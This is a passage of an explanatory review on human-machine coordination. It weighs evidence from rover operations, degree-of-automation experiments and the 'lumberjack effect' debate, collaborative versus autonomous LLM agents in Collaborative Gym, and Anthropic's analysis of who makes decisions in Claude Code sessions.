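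A follow-up study, *Using a Robot Proxy to Create Common Ground in Exploration Tasks* (Stubbs, Wettergreen and Nourbakhsh, 2008), provided the kind of support that the blocks experiment lacked. Users had a software stand-in for the robot, which commented on their plans before the robot carried them out. They did better and worked more efficiently on an exploration task, understood more accurately what the robot could do, and felt more strongly that they were collaborating with it. This is more direct evidence for the claim about neglect, because the study added coordination and performance improved. It doesn't show that the proxy would help more with a more autonomous robot.

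On Mars missions, most of the coordination happens among people on Earth. For *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten operators of the Curiosity and Perseverance rovers for about ten hours in total. Scientists on these missions compete for the rover's time and power, and engineers simulate what it can safely do. The team must agree on an exact plan, often for a single Martian day, before the next transmission.

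The operators described three broad kinds of coordinating work: keeping colleagues up to date as shifts changed, translating between scientists and engineers, and keeping everyone to the deadline. About 40 percent of the remarks that the researchers collected were about translating. The missions created specific jobs for such work months after operations began, when the need became apparent. One operator described running between rooms to follow several conversations and later joining four video meetings at once.

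Chan and colleagues found that scientists start with rough ideas and discover what they want by comparing possible plans. Such a team would not yet have a finished goal to give to software that requires one at the outset. The finding is good evidence that coordination stays necessary when nobody can state the goal exactly in advance.

Chan and colleagues also expect that rovers with more autonomy will need better planning tools and, probably, new specialists to mediate between the scientists and the software. That would support the claim that the need for coordination grows with autonomy, but it is a forecast. The existing coordinating jobs arose because many people share one rover, not because the rover had become more autonomous. Seven of the ten people interviewed had coordinating roles, so the interviews were almost certain to show coordination as important.

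### When the automation fails

The blocks agent never made an error, so that experiment doesn't show what happens when a machine does, which is when people most need to understand it. Human factors researchers have studied machine errors by comparing degrees of automation. The degree rises as a system takes over more of the work or a later stage of it, such as choosing an action instead of only gathering information. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees.

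| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helped people while it worked and left them worse off when it stopped. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a 2020 reply to critics by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, calls this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. In its example, surgeons using a highly automated system to find their way during an operation should work faster and more accurately, but suffer more if the system makes a mistake.

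The correlations run from −1 to +1 and show how consistently a result rose or fell with automation, not by how much. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis only ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly. The trade-off looked sharpest in six experiments where the automation went from analyzing information to choosing an action. Among these, the correlation was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown, but only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown.

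In a larger, more recent study, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students acted as air traffic controllers in a simulator. For half of them, the automation highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the student decided whether they would come too close. For the other half, the automation moved one of the aircraft to a new altitude by itself. Both systems handled 24 of 30 conflicts and missed the same six. Students with the highlighting system resolved the missed conflicts faster. They had been judging pairs of aircraft throughout, while the others had mostly watched.

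In both groups, students resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when their workload or fatigue was higher than usual for them. Leaving people more to do therefore does not guarantee that they will step in well, because the work that keeps them involved can also tire them.

Researchers disagree about whether any of this applies to experienced professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning singled out four experiments whose participants were not students. Only one of these, with air traffic controllers, had measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no relation between that performance and the degree of automation. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning reported their own test with licensed crews in a full nuclear plant simulator. As automation increased, performance in the failure scenario did not get worse, the expected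 drop in workload did not occur, and the crews' awareness of the situation improved.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the automation in this test had never failed. The software guided crews through procedures for testing the plant's pressure relief system, and it was still working when a valve failed to close. The objection is fair, because a test in which the automation keeps working can't show whether operators could manage without it. Wickens and colleagues also objected that the awareness test asked operators which readings were important, not what the readings were. An operator may know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.

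They also objected that the study had only eight crews in each group, perhaps too few to detect a real decline, and no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after the failure. They noted too that Jamieson and Skraaning gave little weight to the crews' own ratings, which suggested that more automation left them less involved. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their conclusion that evidence for the effect in complex work is lacking.

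The nuclear study doesn't refute the lumberjack effect, because it didn't test what happens when the automation fails. But the effect has been shown mostly in students with brief training and may not carry over to professionals, and one experiment with controllers is limited evidence. Wickens and colleagues themselves say the question is open.

The lumberjack effect supports one version of the growing need for coordination, since a person who must take over from a more automated system finds the handover harder, even if it happens no more often. The effect has less to do with the claim about neglect, because the experiments in the meta-analysis mainly varied how much the machine did, not how well it kept people informed. The meta-analysis did check whether clearer displays softened the losses and found no such pattern, but it had too few experiments to rule one out. NASA slides state more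 firmly that transparency can mitigate the problems when a highly automated system fails.

### Agents that can ask and agents that cannot

A more direct test of the claim about neglect would compare an agent that can communicate with an otherwise identical agent that can't. Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with language models in *Collaborative Gym*. Their fully autonomous agents worked alone. Their collaborative agents had the same tools but could also message the person and wait for them to continue. The person and the agent shared a workspace, and both could act at any time. The tasks were planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a research paper, and analyzing a table of data.

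In tests with real users, participants preferred the best collaborative agents to their fully autonomous counterparts in 86 percent of comparisons for travel planning, 74 percent for data analysis and 66 percent for writing related-work sections. People who helped write a travel plan may like it better for that reason, but part of their preference reflects a real advantage, because a plan that suits the traveler's tastes is a better plan. Of the three tasks, travel planning also depends most on wishes that the first request leaves out.

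Results were less favorable when another language model played the user. The simulated user had information that the agent lacked, so the agent could benefit from asking. Some teams still ran out of steps before they delivered anything. The table shows the results for the simpler of two collaborative designs, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent. Quality is scored from 0 to 1 and covers only delivered work. The combined score multiplies quality by the share of work delivered, so undelivered work counts as zero.

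| Task | Agent | Delivered | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | Alone | 87.3% | 0.591 | 0.52 |
| | With simulated user | 74.5% | 0.641 | 0.48 |
| Related work | Alone | 96.0% | 0.583 | 0.56 |
| | With simulated user | 98.0% | 0.588 | 0.58 |
| Data analysis | Alone | 99.1% | 0.408 | 0.40 |
| | With simulated user | 92.7% | 0.311 | 0.29 |

The collaborative agent produced better travel plans but fewer of them, and the agent that worked alone had a slightly higher combined score. In data analysis, collaboration reduced both the quality of the work and the amount delivered. GPT-4-turbo, an older OpenAI model, also did worse on both when collaborating. Shao and colleagues report only that collaborative teams tended to do better work when they delivered, so these exceptions don't contradict their finding. Still, the ability to send messages isn't enough to make an agent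 a good partner.

They also measured how evenly the two parties shared the initiative, meaning how often each one's messages directed the work or settled what both understood. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the person's and the agent's shares of such messages, the measure is

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂)

Initiative entropy is 1 if the person and the agent take the initiative equally often and 0 if one of them always does. A 90–10 split gives 0.47. With GPT-4o, the averages were 0.42 for travel, 0.16 for related work and 0.10 for data analysis, so one party led most of the time. With real users, Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65 percent of cases and awareness failures, such as losing track of the shared work, in 40 percent.

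These results support the claim that neglecting coordination harms performance, at least for work that depends on what the user knows or wants. Bad coordination, though, can be worse than none. The results don't show whether the need for coordination grows as models improve, because all the models tested date from 2024 and could do far less alone than those of late 2026. A better model might need fewer answers from its user, or it might ask better questions and gain more from the answers.

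### Who decides in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines how people divide decisions with a much more capable agent at work. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and judged whether the user or Claude had made each one. Choices about the aim, the general approach and the standard for finished work counted as planning, and choices about particular files, code and commands counted as execution.

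On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions. In terms of self-directedness, Claude was mostly free to choose the means, while users largely set the goals. The amount of unsupervised work also varied with who made the decisions. Claude took about eight actions per instruction when the user made nearly all the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made nearly all the planning decisions.

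These results seem to strongly support the claim that coordination stays necessary, but partly because Anthropic counted only interactive sessions, in which a person is present by definition. A company that has Claude process a thousand files overnight would not appear in the data, and Anthropic acknowledges that non-interactive use is a substantial part of total use. The shares are also averages over seven months, so they can't show whether users decided less as the models improved.

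Johnson and Vera describe the growing need in terms of people's *skills*, and the study also has data on these. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task at hand on a five-point scale. An accountant who has never programmed but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert. The transcript showed verifiable success, such as passing tests, in 15 percent of sessions with novices and 28 to 33 percent of sessions with users at intermediate level and above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code written 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else.

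Knowing how to program mattered less. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30 percent of their sessions, compared with about 26 percent for people in other jobs. This fits Bradshaw and colleagues' view that more autonomous machines call for different expertise. When an agent writes the code, the user still has to decide what the code should do and notice when it does something else. But the benefit of expertise levels off early, since experts did only modestly better than intermediates. If the need for human skill kept growing, experts would probably have had a large advantage.

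Experts also got more work out of each instruction. A typical instruction from a novice set off five actions and about 600 words of output, while one from an expert set off 12 actions and 3,200 words. Most of that gap seems to reflect the kind of work experts do. When Anthropic compared users with similar tasks, occupations and models, each step up the expertise scale came with 9 percent more actions and 13 percent more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that comes to about 1.4 times the actions and 1.6 times the output, compared with 2.4 and 5.3 times without those controls.

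Even the adjusted figures may overstate the effect of expertise. Claude judged expertise partly by whether the user or Claude tended to correct the other, so a confusing bug that made a session go badly may also have made the user look like a novice. Anthropic also couldn't observe whether anyone later used the code. Still, the figures suggest that a person who understands the problem can coordinate less often and get more done. That agrees with Anthropic's earlier finding that experienced users more often let the agent act without manual approval, though they also interrupted it more often. In both cases, people gave the agent more freedom and focused their attention where their own knowledge was useful.
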